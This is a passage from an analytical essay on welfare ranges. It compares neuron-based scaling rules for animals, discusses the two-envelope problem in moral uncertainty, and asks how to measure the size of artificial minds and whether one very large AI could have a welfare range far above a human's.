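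*Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (Brobin, 2026) describes a simpler version with three models. An additive model adds up 48 behavioural traits, a neurophysiological model combines neuron counts with neuron density, and an equality model gives every species the same range. The team gave them weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent respectively, restoring the equality model it had once dropped.

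Brobin objects that the additive model treats traits as present or absent when most come in degrees. Shrimp and bonobos are both social, but a bonobo's social life is far more complex. A longer list of narrower traits might also show larger differences between species, since cognitively sophisticated animals probably have many abilities that a list of 48 leaves out. Some of the traits may not widen a welfare range at all. Anxiety, for example, might crowd out other feelings without making an animal's worst moment any worse.

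He also asks why the scores should be added. Suppose an animal lacks 20 of the 48 traits. If each trait adds one point, the animal's range is 28/48, or 0.58 of a human's. If each trait multiplies the range by 1.1, the range is 0.15 of a human's. Adding also gives any animal with at least one trait a range of at least 1/48 of a human's, so no such animal could have a range 391 times narrower. The additive model therefore can't be used to test the linear neuron rule, because it excludes differences that large before anyone looks at an animal.

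Fischer replied on 10 June 2026 that he agreed with all these limitations. He pointed out that better research on fish and flies would probably raise their scores, while treating traits as matters of degree would lower some. He called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He thinks they make sense only when combined with the general arguments that differences between species are likely to be small under hedonism, and with a policy of not assuming differences one cannot justify. He added that people should have low confidence in the alternatives too.

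If the main reason to expect small differences is the argument about what feelings are for, the hundred traits add less support than they appear to. That argument leaves open that intensity could rise as a by-product of other changes, or that experiences differ in size. Someone who gives those possibilities more weight has no strong reason to accept 0.332, but also has no better-supported figure to replace it. Doubts about 0.332 do not make an estimate of 1/391 more reliable.

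An earlier objection was that the scores are probably too high because the literature review found few traits that animals clearly lack. Fischer's team accepted that this might justify lowering the scores by 25 to 50 per cent, but not by 90 per cent.

### Rival estimates from a single exponent

Vasco Grilo, who has written a series of estimates of animal welfare, returns to a single formula in a comment on Brobin's post. He reports that a power rule with an exponent of 0.188 fits the ranges in *Weighing animal welfare* fairly well. That book, edited by Fischer (2024), presents the same project's results. The formula gives a chicken 0.33, almost exactly the earlier median. It fits the earlier medians less well for small brains, giving bees 0.12 and salmon with 13 million neurons 0.19, compared with 0.071 and 0.056 in the table.

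The match doesn't show that having more neurons widens the welfare range. Brobin suggests that animals may need more neurons to have more cognitive abilities, and the additive model counts abilities. If Brobin is right, any measure that rises with the number of abilities would show a similar pattern.

The formula becomes more controversial when it is applied to animals other than those used to fit it. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* (Grilo, 2025) multiplies welfare ranges by population sizes and by estimates of how well the animals are doing, for groups that include soil mites and nematodes. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons. With an exponent of 0.188, it has 2.6 per cent of a human's welfare range, so the ranges of 39 nematodes add up to one human's. With an exponent of 2/5 it takes about 2,400 nematodes, and with a linear rule 285 million. *More animal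 farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?* therefore tries a range of exponents, including zero, which makes all welfare ranges equal. Grilo now considers exponents up to 2 reasonable.

*Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* extends the project's assumptions further, to single-celled life, and reports that Fischer doesn't think the method applies to silkworms or anything simpler. That is a sensible limit for a method built on behavioural traits, although silkworms are in the published table. But this limit is a threshold, and most of the total welfare in these calculations depends on where it is set.

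### Measuring in humans or in chickens

Suppose someone has 90 per cent credence that chickens and humans have equal ranges and 10 per cent credence in the linear rule. The natural next step is to take the average. With the human range as the unit, a chicken is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/391 ≈ 0.90 humans

With the chicken range as the unit, a human is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 391 = 40 chickens

If a chicken is worth 0.90 humans, a human should be worth 1.1 chickens. But when we average across the theories using chickens as the unit, the same credences make a human worth 40 chickens. The choice of unit can therefore change whom we help. Suppose 10 people and 20 chickens are all in the worst pain they can feel, and we can help only one group. Measured in humans, the people's suffering comes to 10 units and the chickens' to 18, so we would help the chickens. Measured in chickens, the totals are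 400 and 20, so we would help the people.

| | Human, in humans | Chicken, in humans | Human, in chickens | Chicken, in chickens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges (90%) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear rule (10%) | 1 | 0.0026 | 391 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.90 | 40 | 1 |

The calculations differ in what the linear rule would imply if it were correct. In the first, chickens would feel very little, so wrongly neglecting people in favour of chickens loses at most one unit of value per person. In the second, people would feel an enormous amount, and a 10 per cent chance of that is enough to determine the result. Small credences in steep rules widen the gap. One per cent credence in the square rule would add over 1,500 chickens to the value of a human in the second calculation, but could lower the value of a chicken by at most 0.01 units in the first.

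The choice of unit also matters when combining models. In an average of eight equally weighted models with the human welfare range set to 1, a neuron-count model that puts chickens near zero can lower their average by at most an eighth. If the chicken welfare range were set to 1 instead, that model alone would add 49 to the human average.

Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids the contradiction. It makes a human worth 1.8 chickens and a chicken worth 0.55 humans, which are consistent. But the result is no longer the expected amount of welfare, and the method fails if any theory gives chickens a welfare range of zero.

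### The two-envelope problem

The puzzle resembles an older one in which two envelopes contain cash, one twice as much as the other. Someone picks an envelope containing an amount *C* and considers switching. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold *C*/2 or 2*C*, which averages 1.25*C*, so switching looks better. By the same reasoning, switching back would then look better too.

If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, switching is equally likely to gain or lose $10. The calculation is mistaken because *C* stands for $10 when switching gains and $20 when it loses, so it adds fractions of different amounts.

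In Tomasik's version, one button spares a human from pain and another spares two elephants. He supposes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, an old figure that he knows is wrong. He gives 50% credence to weighting each individual equally and 50% to weighting by neuron count. If the unit of value is helping the human, then helping the elephants is worth either 2 or 1/2, an average of 1.25, so the elephants' button looks better. But if the unit is helping the two elephants, then helping the human is worth either 1/2 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so the human's button looks better.

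Tomasik thinks the puzzle has a solution when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose pleasure is the number of neurons firing per second in certain parts of the brain. Scientists have measured this in humans and call the human figure 1, but they think two elephants are equally likely to have 0.5 or 2 in total. The elephants' expected pleasure is then 1.25 and the human's is 1, so making the elephants happy does more good. No matching argument favors the human, because the human figure is known. If scientists had measured elephants and were unsure about humans, making the human happy could do more good.

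Tomasik thinks moral uncertainty is different. If one theory values elephants by their neurons and another values them as individuals, each theory specifies only how to trade one creature against another. Multiplying all the values in the neuron theory by 1,000 leaves its recommendations unchanged, and nothing in either theory rules this out. But the average of the two theories now favours the human, by 500.5 to 251. Tomasik compares this to asking someone torn between a theory about suffering and a theory about honesty how many stubbed toes are as bad as a lie.

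Whether the chicken puzzle has an answer therefore depends on whether the uncertainty is about facts or values. For someone who thinks that intensity is a fact about a chicken's mind but is unsure how neurons relate to it, the uncertainty is about facts. Tomasik thinks that deciding how much a chicken suffers is partly a choice about what to care about, so for him much of the uncertainty is about values.

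### Fixing the human value

*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller, 2024) defends Rethink Priorities' practice of measuring welfare relative to humans. Shiller argues that people know from their own experience how bad pain is, and that learning the true ratio between human and chicken suffering would not make a migraine any better or worse. So if the linear rule turned out to be true, we should conclude that chickens feel less than we thought, not that we feel more. On this view, the 0.90 in the example is right and the 40 is a mistake, because the second calculation holds the chicken's range fixed, and that is the range we don't know.

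The argument covers only some kinds of uncertainty. Shiller says the project assumed one moral theory, hedonism, and its uncertainty was mostly about how observable traits relate to feeling. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* shows what can happen when the moral theory is also uncertain. Its example gives hedonism a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, animal charities do 500 times as much good as global health charities. If it is false, global health scores 1,000 and animal welfare scores 1. Global health has the higher average score because more is at stake if hedonism is false. Knowing how a migraine feels doesn't help determine whether those two sets of numbers belong on one scale.

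Commenters on Shiller's post raised a problem of symmetry. One of them, titotal, imagines that a human astronaut and an alien meet in space just as each loses a friend overboard, and they can save only one. Both believe that moral worth is proportional to neuron count. The human knows his own species' count, *N*, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the alien's is the same, a 25 per cent chance that it is a tenth as high and a 25 per cent chance that it is ten times as high. The alien's expected count is then

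0.5*N* + 0.25 × 0.1*N* + 0.25 × 10*N* = 3.025*N*

The human therefore tries to save the alien. The alien reasons the same way about humans and tries to save the human. According to titotal, this shows the method is wrong, since the two are in the same position and should rescue whoever is closer.

Shiller replies that they are not in the same position, because each knows what its own experience is like but not the other's. He admits the result is a bit weird. Lukas Finnveden develops the objection by imagining a person who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain. She thinks an alien may count for half as much as a human, the same, or twice as much, and without any experience to go on, she has no reason to favour the human or the alien. She accepts a penny to switch her help from the alien to a human. Then she has some experiences and starts measuring in human units. She now finds that the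 alien is worth more on average, so she pays two pennies to switch back and ends up with a loss she could have predicted from the start.

Shiller answers that this person's beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose human and alien experience could each be worth 1 or 2, and she knows that they differ. If she learns that human experience is worth 2, she should conclude that the alien's is worth 1, rather than think it equally likely to be half or double. To keep the odds equal whatever she learns, she would have to favour the alien from the start or hold beliefs that cause other problems. Michael St. Jules adds that nobody is in her position, since people already know how pain feels when they consider the question.

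The reply succeeds against the money argument, but it also makes the 0.90 less secure. If the odds about another creature should depend on how intense our own feelings are, then we can't set them at 90 and 10 per cent by looking at theories alone. Someone who thought human feelings were unusually strong for a conscious animal should expect chickens to feel less. We know from introspection how our pain feels, but we can't compare it with the pain of other species to judge whether it is unusual.

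Under some theories, introspection may not fix the human value. If Bostrom is right that experience can vary in quantity without the subject noticing, a person can know how a migraine feels without knowing how much of it there is. She also couldn't detect hidden subjects. Shiller says that the project did not average over theories on which the amount of neural tissue matters beyond how the experience feels. But those theories supply some of the main reasons for a linear rule, so fixing the human value solves the problem for theories about felt intensity but not for these.

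### Deciding without a common unit

Shiller suggests that when two theories agree about something for the same reasons, the agreement can set the exchange rate between them. For example, a theory might value pleasure exactly as hedonism does and also value autonomy. A given pleasure is then worth the same on both theories, and the value of autonomy follows from how much pleasure is worth giving up for it under the second theory. Two versions of hedonism might likewise agree about simple pains and differ only over complex ones. This method is more convincing than choosing an arbitrary unit, but it can't help two people who disagree about the simple pains themselves.

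Another proposal, the zero-one rule, assigns 0 to the worst outcome under each theory and 1 to the best. In the elephant case, helping the elephants achieves 2/3 of what is possible if all three individuals count equally and 1/3 if they are weighted by neuron count. Helping the human achieves 1/3 and 2/3, respectively. Both options average 1/2, so the rule ranks them equally. Tomasik rejects it as a general method because it would usually require selfishness from someone unsure whether only her own welfare matters or every animal's on Earth does. It is much easier to get halfway to the best possible life for oneself than for all animals.

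Tomasik considers valuing both individuals and brain size by giving each animal a fixed weight plus an amount that grows with its brain. This avoids choosing between the theories, but someone unsure how large the fixed weight should be still has the original problem. He also doubts the formula because the fixed weight would make up most of the total for very small creatures, so an insect would count for little more than a bacterium.

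He prefers a moral parliament, in which a faction for each theory controls a share of the resources and can bargain with the others. With the credences above, a donor with $100,000 would let the equal-ranges faction direct $90,000 and the linear faction $10,000. No faction can take over merely by claiming that more is at stake under its theory. The drawbacks are that the donor doesn't maximise any single quantity and that it isn't clear how the factions should bargain.

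If the published estimates for hen campaigns are roughly right, the campaigns are more cost-effective than global health charities even under the linear rule. The two factions would then support the same campaigns whichever unit they chose. A faction that believed in the square rule, under which one human counts the same as 153,000 chickens, would still give its money to global health charities.

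## What counts as size in an artificial mind?

An artificial mind has no neurons to count, so anyone applying a scaling rule to one has to choose another measure of size. The possible measures can differ by a factor of a hundred or more for the same machine.

### Units, parameters, memory and operations

Most current AI systems are neural networks. Their closest equivalent to a neuron is a unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The weights are the network's parameters, which training adjusts. They correspond loosely to the strengths of synapses. If each of 1,000 units sends its output to the same 1,000 others, the network has 2,000 units and a million parameters.

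A chip calculates one unit's output and then uses the same circuits to calculate another's, so a unit isn't a physical part in the way a neuron is. A language model also repeats the whole calculation for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Someone who counts units has to decide whether a unit that the chip calculates 100 times in a second counts once or 100 times.

Parameters are easier to count, but in some models most of them are inactive at any given time. A "mixture-of-experts" model might have a trillion parameters and use only 50 billion for any one token.

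Memory depends on choices that have little to do with the mind. A developer can store each parameter in 16 bits or in 4, so the same model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes or about 200. A computer can also save memory by doing more arithmetic. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store all the synaptic weights, so his computer regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. With more memory, he could have run the same simulation using fewer operations, which would have made it larger in memory but smaller in computation.

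The measure closest to information-processing capacity is the number of operations a system performs per second while it runs. Researchers usually count floating-point operations, which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. These operations are not a fixed unit, however. Nvidia's H100 AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on numbers in one common format and about 4 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers. Shiller (2026) points out in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that simpler numbers need fewer transistors, but each operation on them is less useful to a program.

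The table compares a human brain with Llama-3 405B, a language model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, so a model producing 100 tokens a second performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second. (Shiller gives 8 × 10¹⁴, which is ten times what this formula produces.)

| Measure | Llama-3 405B | Human brain | Model relative to brain |
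|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters or synapses | 4 × 10¹¹ | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1/1,500 |
| Operations per second | 8 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's best guess) | 1/12 |

Training compute, the total number of operations used to create a model, is the wrong quantity for a welfare range. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognises images. It takes about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, and those were finished before anyone used the program. Training the same network for twice as long would have doubled the training compute without adding parameters or increasing the work done per picture. A system might conceivably have feelings during training, but the total would still measure processing over weeks or months, whereas a welfare range concerns a single moment.

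### How many brains is a data centre?

To convert operations per second into brains, one needs an estimate for the brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The most common one multiplies the number of synapses by how often signals cross them. One calculation he cites assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, firing about once a second:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 1 = 10¹⁵

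If each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations a second and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

Carlsmith finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match what the brain can do, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10 per cent. He warns that the science is far from settled, but Shiller still used 10¹⁵ in 2026.

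A cluster of 200,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second has a total capacity of 2 × 10²⁰.

| Operations per second for one brain | Brains in the cluster |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 20 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2,000 |
| 10²¹ | 0.2 |

All of these figures would be four times as high if the chips used 8-bit numbers. They would be lower if based on the work chips actually do, since programs rarely keep them running at their maximum rate. The result also depends on how much of the brain is included. Shiller notes that much of it controls the body or handles sensation and movement, and suggests that the parts a mind needs might take only a tenth as many operations, or fewer. At a tenth, the middle estimate would rise from 200,000 minds to 2 million.

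These numbers describe hardware. Carlsmith asked how many operations would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and he explicitly left out consciousness and moral status. He compared the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would do the same job, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge equals. Similarly, 10¹⁵ operations might be enough to do what a brain does, but that would not make 10¹⁵ the brain's true size, and a better program might need far fewer.

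A machine would also need suitable software, enough memory and fast enough connections between its parts. The cluster has the same capacity whether it is running a mind, forecasting the weather or idle. "200,000 brains" is therefore an estimate of how many programs as capable as a brain the cluster could run if someone knew how to write them.

### A larger mind or a faster one?

The same number of operations per second can support minds of very different kinds. If one human-sized mind running at human speed takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster could run any of the following:

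| Arrangement | Number of minds | Size relative to a human | Speed relative to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many ordinary minds | 200,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One fast mind | 1 | 1 | 200,000 |
| One large mind | 1 | 200,000 | 1 |
| One large, fast mind | 1 | 200 | 1,000 |

For a single mind, the number of operations per second is its size multiplied by its speed:

*C* = *m* × *s*

Here *C* is the number of operations per second of clock time, *m* is the number of operations per second of the mind's own experience, and *s* is the number of seconds the mind experiences per second of clock time. Only *m* could be relevant to the welfare range. If the fast mind had a headache for an hour of clock time, it would experience about 23 years of pain, but the pain would not have to be worse at any moment than a human's.

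Speeding up a chip's clock mostly shortens the wait between steps. The mind wouldn't notice these waits, just as a patient doesn't notice hours under anaesthetic. A faster clock can therefore fit more experience into an hour without changing what the experience is like.

Separating size from speed requires knowing how much processing goes into a second of the machine's experience, and nobody knows this for any AI system. Shiller treats 100 tokens as the equivalent of one second. If 10 tokens were the right figure, the same model would count as one tenth the size and, at the same rate of output, ten times as fast.

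A machine also can't be both arbitrarily large and arbitrarily fast, because signals take time to cross it. Suppose a signal crosses 10 centimetres of human brain at 10 metres a second, which takes 10 milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre covers about 2,000 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide, running at human speed, could exchange signals between its ends as quickly as a brain does. To keep the delay as short relative to its thoughts, a machine thinking 1,000 times faster could be at most 2 kilometres across, and one thinking 200,000 times faster could be at most 10 metres across. At 700 watts each, the 200,000 chips would give off 140 megawatts of heat, far too much to remove from a space that small.

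Actual machines have tighter limits, because the equipment between chips adds delays and can carry only so much data. Carlsmith notes that the bottleneck is often how quickly data reaches the chips, rather than how many operations they can perform. Some steps also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If 1 per cent of a computation must happen one step at a time, extra chips cannot make it run more than 100 times as fast as on one chip.

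Signal delay makes a single mind that is both enormous and very fast much less plausible, though it does not rule out an enormous one that thinks at human speed. A signal takes at least 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre, and in that time a chip that takes 2 billion steps a second completes 10,000 of them. The more a region can compute before it receives signals from the rest of the machine, the more the whole resembles several minds sending each other messages.

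### One model, many conversations

Since a welfare range belongs to an individual, we also have to decide how much of the computing belongs to each individual. Companies usually load a language model's weights onto a group of chips that process many users' conversations together, rather than running a separate copy for each user. Fetching the weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, so the chips save time by applying each weight they fetch to a whole batch of conversations. The system keeps a separate record of what the user and the model have written in each conversation. When the user replies an hour later, different chips in another building may use that record to continue.

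According to Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, the philosopher David Chalmers considers four candidates for what users are talking to: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" that may be spread over several machines, and the thread of a particular conversation. The size depends heavily on which one is counted. Suppose a company runs one model on 1,000 groups of chips, each group handles 100 conversations at once, and each conversation takes 10¹⁴ operations a second.

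| What the individual is | Number of individuals | Operations per second for each | Size in brains at 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 |
| A running instance on one group of chips | 1,000 | 10¹⁶ | 10 |
| A conversation | 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |

The weights give the model the same knowledge and much the same character in every conversation, which is a reason to call it one individual. But the weights are only a list of numbers and compute nothing while stored on a disk. Treating all the running copies as one mind would also give that mind 100,000 streams of thought that don't influence one another. A running instance does compute, but it mixes the work of unrelated conversations, and a conversation can move from one instance to another.

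In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers chooses the conversation, arguing that users interact with a virtual entity bound to the conversation's memory. He describes this entity as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which does not commit him to its having a genuine mind. A conversation has a continuous memory and can pursue an aim from one reply to the next. But it can also branch, as when a user changes an early message and continues both versions. Identifying what users are talking to also does not necessarily settle who, if anyone, feels something. Each reply could be a separate brief process, and the lasting individual could exist only in the way a character in a novel does.

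Even a conversation may not have its own separate computation. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers a chat whose computation would be conscious if run alone. It is unclear whether that computation would still be conscious when the chips interweave it with the computations for many other chats. In another paper, Shiller discusses a definition that requires the components carrying out an algorithm to belong mainly to one computational system. A brain meets that requirement, but a conversation running on shared chips seems to fail it.

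Congdon finds the question of where the individual is located interesting but thinks it leads to a dead end. The question still matters for welfare ranges, because the answers in the table differ by a factor of 100,000. If the conversation is the individual, a company that buys more chips to serve more users creates more individuals without enlarging any of them. An individual would grow only if the company used a larger model or more computation per reply.

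### Counting digital minds by their roles

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller acknowledges that it is hard to separate one artificial individual from another, citing Chalmers and a 2025 paper by Register, *Individuating artificial moral patients*. Shiller therefore counts the interfaces that users interact with. If one model on one cluster acts as a virtual friend to 100 people, it counts as 100 digital minds.

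A system qualifies as a digital mind by its observable traits, whether or not it feels anything. The five traits are consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to deal with an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. Shiller scores each from 1 to 3, squares the total, and divides by 225, the highest possible squared total. A virtual friend with a total of 14 gets 196/225, or 0.87.

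Forecasts of consumer demand give a median of about 5 million digital minds in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2050. As a check, Shiller also estimates how many minds the world's AI chips could support. In a moderate scenario for 2030, with 0.01 per cent of computing capacity going to digital minds, the chips could run about 62,000 minds if each needs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Changing only that requirement, to the computation needed by the small language model Llama-2 7B, raises the number about 700-fold, to 44 million.

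Shiller distinguishes four meanings of "scale" for digital minds: the number of individuals, the amount of cognitive work, the amount of welfare, and the effect on society. The main forecasts are of the number of individuals, so a virtual friend counts once whether it runs on a small model or an enormous one. Some results weight minds by their traits and active hours, but not by how much computing each one uses. That is reasonable for predicting how many AI companions or employees there will be, but it doesn't estimate how much any of them could feel.

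### More machine without more feeling

Even after we choose an individual, we could make it larger without changing what it does. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares a computer made of Lego with one made of individual atoms. If both ran the same program and controlled identical robots, the robots would behave identically. Tomasik thinks the two computers would matter about equally, even though one might fill a room and the other might be too small to see.

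Someone who thinks thicker wires add feeling could reply that the Lego computer contains enough matter for millions of atomic computers. Tomasik answers that what this matter could become is different from what it is. When a tiny creature stubs its toe, the matter in its universe could in principle be rearranged into a vast number of creatures stubbing their toes, but this doesn't make the original injury a cosmic disaster.

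Counting the steps in a program, which Tomasik calls its algorithmic size, avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose a machine ranks 1,000 warning signals by strength to decide which one to act on. Bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring items and swaps those in the wrong order, would need up to about 500,000 comparisons. Quicksort, which keeps dividing the list into stronger and weaker signals, would typically need about 11,000. Both produce the same ranking and response. If feeling were proportional to the number of steps, the slower method could make the machine feel about 45 times as much. Tomasik finds this kind of result wrong. It would also mean that a programmer could reduce the machine's suffering by making its code more efficient.

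A system can also grow in ways that are unrelated to pleasant or unpleasant feeling. A larger language model may know more languages and more facts about chemistry. Shiller imagines a future with such abundant computing that a service uses 10,000 times as much as it does today to make a user's picture slightly better. Suppose that 10¹² of a system's 10¹⁴ operations per second produce pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and engineers then expand everything else until the total reaches 10¹⁶. The system is now a hundred times as large, but the part that produces feeling hasn't changed. The elephant's cerebellum raises the same difficulty, though researchers have some idea which regions of animal brains take part in pain. Nobody has identified a part of any AI system that produces pleasant or unpleasant feeling, so researchers can't count only the relevant operations.

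The choice of level also affects how we measure the brain. Tomasik points out that a living brain does a great deal of processing below the level of neurons, such as pumping ions and reading genes, which a simulation of its neurons would leave out. He is unsure how much extra weight, if any, this deserves. Carlsmith cites estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from 10¹⁵ operations a second for a simple model of the brain's networks to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. The 200,000 chips amount to 200,000 brains by the lowest estimate and about 2 × 10⁻²³ of a brain by the highest.

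## Could one very large artificial mind have a welfare range far above a human's?

On a middle estimate of the brain's computing power, a cluster of 200,000 AI chips can perform as many operations per second as 200,000 human brains. If one mind used the whole cluster, and that mind was conscious and a single subject rather than many, a linear scaling rule would imply that it could feel 200,000 times as much as a person. Possibly no machine will ever meet those conditions.

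In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require giving such a monster everything, and Nozick took this as an objection to the theory. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that machines could make the thought experiment real. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary", meaning a being far better than humans at turning resources into its own welfare. They distinguish this from a being whose interests count for more than a human's because of its higher moral status.

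Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways digital minds could get more welfare from resources than humans do, but most of them would not widen a welfare range. A digital mind might need few resources to run, be easy to copy or think quickly. It might have preferences that are easy to satisfy, or spend more time near the top of an ordinary range because its designers had removed boredom. Under hedonism, only a mind's size and the intensity of feeling its designers build in could give it a wider range than a human's.

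### Is human size special?

Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds ranging from insect-like ones to ones with more computing power than all humans combined. Larger minds cost more to build and presumably have more capacity for welfare. If welfare grows more slowly with size than cost does, spending a given budget on vast numbers of tiny minds produces the most welfare, but if it grows faster, a few giant minds would be best.

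Human-sized minds would be the best choice only if the relationship between a mind's size and its welfare changed at about human size. For example, doubling a mind's size might more than double its welfare up to that point and less than double it beyond it. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be a somewhat unlikely coincidence, unless one defines well-being in terms of human experience.

This is a reasonable argument that some other size is more efficient than ours, but that size could be smaller. Efficiency also differs from welfare range. A mind could have 30 times a human's range and still be an inefficient use of computing power if running it took 1,000 times as much.

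The table applies the scaling rules to three ways of using the same hardware, assuming that the hardware a mind needs is proportional to its size. Each figure is the total welfare range of all the minds, where one human's range is 1. The logarithmic rule treats a human-scale machine as having 86 billion neurons.

| Rule | One mind, 1,000 times human scale | 1,000 minds of human scale | 1 million minds, a thousandth of human scale |
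|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Logarithm | 1.3 | 1,000 | 726,000 |
| Power, *a* = 2/5 | 16 | 1,000 | 63,000 |
| Square root | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Linear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Square | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

If capacity for feeling grows with the square root of a mind's size, a mind 1,000 times the size of a human's can feel about 32 times as much as a person. Dividing the same hardware into 1,000 human-sized minds would give 1,000 times a person's capacity in total. One large mind would have more total capacity than the smaller minds only if capacity grew faster than in direct proportion to size. The main argument for such a rule was based on the number of possible connections between neurons, but most of those connections don't exist.

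The figures in the last column hold only if very small minds can be conscious. A thousandth of human scale is 86 million neurons, fewer than half as many as a chicken has. If that were too few for consciousness, the million small minds would have no welfare at all, and the rules flatter than linear would favour minds just above the minimum size. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers seem to allow extremely small conscious systems, so the minimum might be very low.

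A large mind could be a super-beneficiary only because hardware is cheap. Suppose running a human-scale digital mind costs a hundredth as much as supporting a person. A mind 1,000 times larger would then cost as much as ten people. If welfare range grows with the square root of size, that mind would have about 32 times a person's range, or about three times as much range per dollar. The same money could run 1,000 human-scale minds, which together would have 100 times as much range per dollar as a person.

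People can also mistake the number of digital minds for evidence about how much each one can feel. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post for Arb Research, objects to Shulman and Bostrom counting rapid copying as one way to create super-beneficiaries. A hundred billion digital minds might have more total welfare than humanity even if each was no better than a person at turning resources into welfare.

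Commercial demand may also favour many minds over a single enormous one. Shiller expects virtual friends, personal secretaries and computer-game characters to make up most digital minds in a typical scenario. He thinks companies may also use large numbers of minds that each contribute a little to a big project, if computing power becomes plentiful enough.

### Averaging over the rules

The choice of rule affects the estimate much more than uncertainty about the machine's size does. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power make the 200,000-chip cluster equal to between 2,000 and 20 million brains. This gives a welfare range 45 to 4,500 times a human's under the square root rule, but only 1.3 to 1.7 times under the logarithmic rule. If we keep the middle estimate of 200,000 brains and change the rule, the result ranges from 1 times a human's under equal ranges to 200,000 times under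 the linear rule and 40 billion times under the square rule.

Someone unsure which rule is right might average over them. With 10 per cent credence in the linear rule and 90 per cent in equal ranges, a mind 1,000 times human scale is worth

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 101 humans

If the machine's range is the unit instead, a human is worth

0.1 × 1/1,000 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 0.90 machines

which makes the machine worth only about 1.1 humans. The same conflict arose for chickens. Shiller's answer, to measure everything in human units, would support the figure of 101, but it doesn't cover some of the theories that best support a linear rule.

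In human units, the linear rule can lower a chicken's value by at most 10 per cent, but it supplies 100 of the machine's 101 units. Anyone who uses human units to defend a high value for chickens should therefore expect them to produce a high value for enormous machines as well.

This effect has no limit. If a mind is 200,000 times human scale, a credence of one in a thousand in the linear rule adds 200 times a human's welfare range to the average. A company could raise the figure further by connecting more chips, without anyone learning anything about how machines feel. A moral parliament avoids this, because a faction with 10 per cent of the credence controls 10 per cent of the budget however large the machine is.

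### From evolved brains to designed machines

The scaling rules come from arguments about animals, almost all of which have smaller brains than humans. The African elephant has more neurons than a human, but nobody knows its welfare range. So a rule that worked perfectly for chickens, pigs and humans might still fail for anything larger.

For example, suppose that a mind's range is

*R* = 2*x* / (1 + *x*)

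where *x* is its size relative to a human brain. A chicken's range is then 0.005 of a human's, compared with 0.0026 under the linear rule. Since estimates of a chicken's range differ by far more than a factor of two, comparisons between chickens and humans could hardly distinguish the two rules. But for a mind 1,000 times human scale, this formula gives a range of just under 2, while the linear rule gives 1,000. The formula is invented, and it illustrates how little the animal evidence constrains the answer.

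Chickens and humans also share many features that a machine may lack, including neurons, hormones, bodies that can be injured, and many brain structures inherited from a common ancestor. If larger brains feel more, this could be because some particular circuit tends to grow along with the rest of the brain. A developer who enlarges a machine can expand only the parts that are useful for its work, which may not include any equivalent of that circuit.

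In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin suggest that digital minds could have deeper or more intense pleasant and unpleasant experiences than any that natural selection has produced. They also point out that no well-developed theory explains what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant without depending on details of animal brains. A machine's welfare range might therefore greatly exceed a human's, and nobody could tell from its size or design.

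The evidence about intelligence doesn't transfer easily to machines either. Rethink Priorities found that emotional complexity generally seems to go with a wider range of intensity, while the effects of intelligence are mixed. But animals have these traits in combinations that evolution produced. A machine could have an excellent memory and a vast knowledge of chemistry without having more emotions than a mouse. The effect of making it larger would depend on what its developers added.

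### Setting intensity by design

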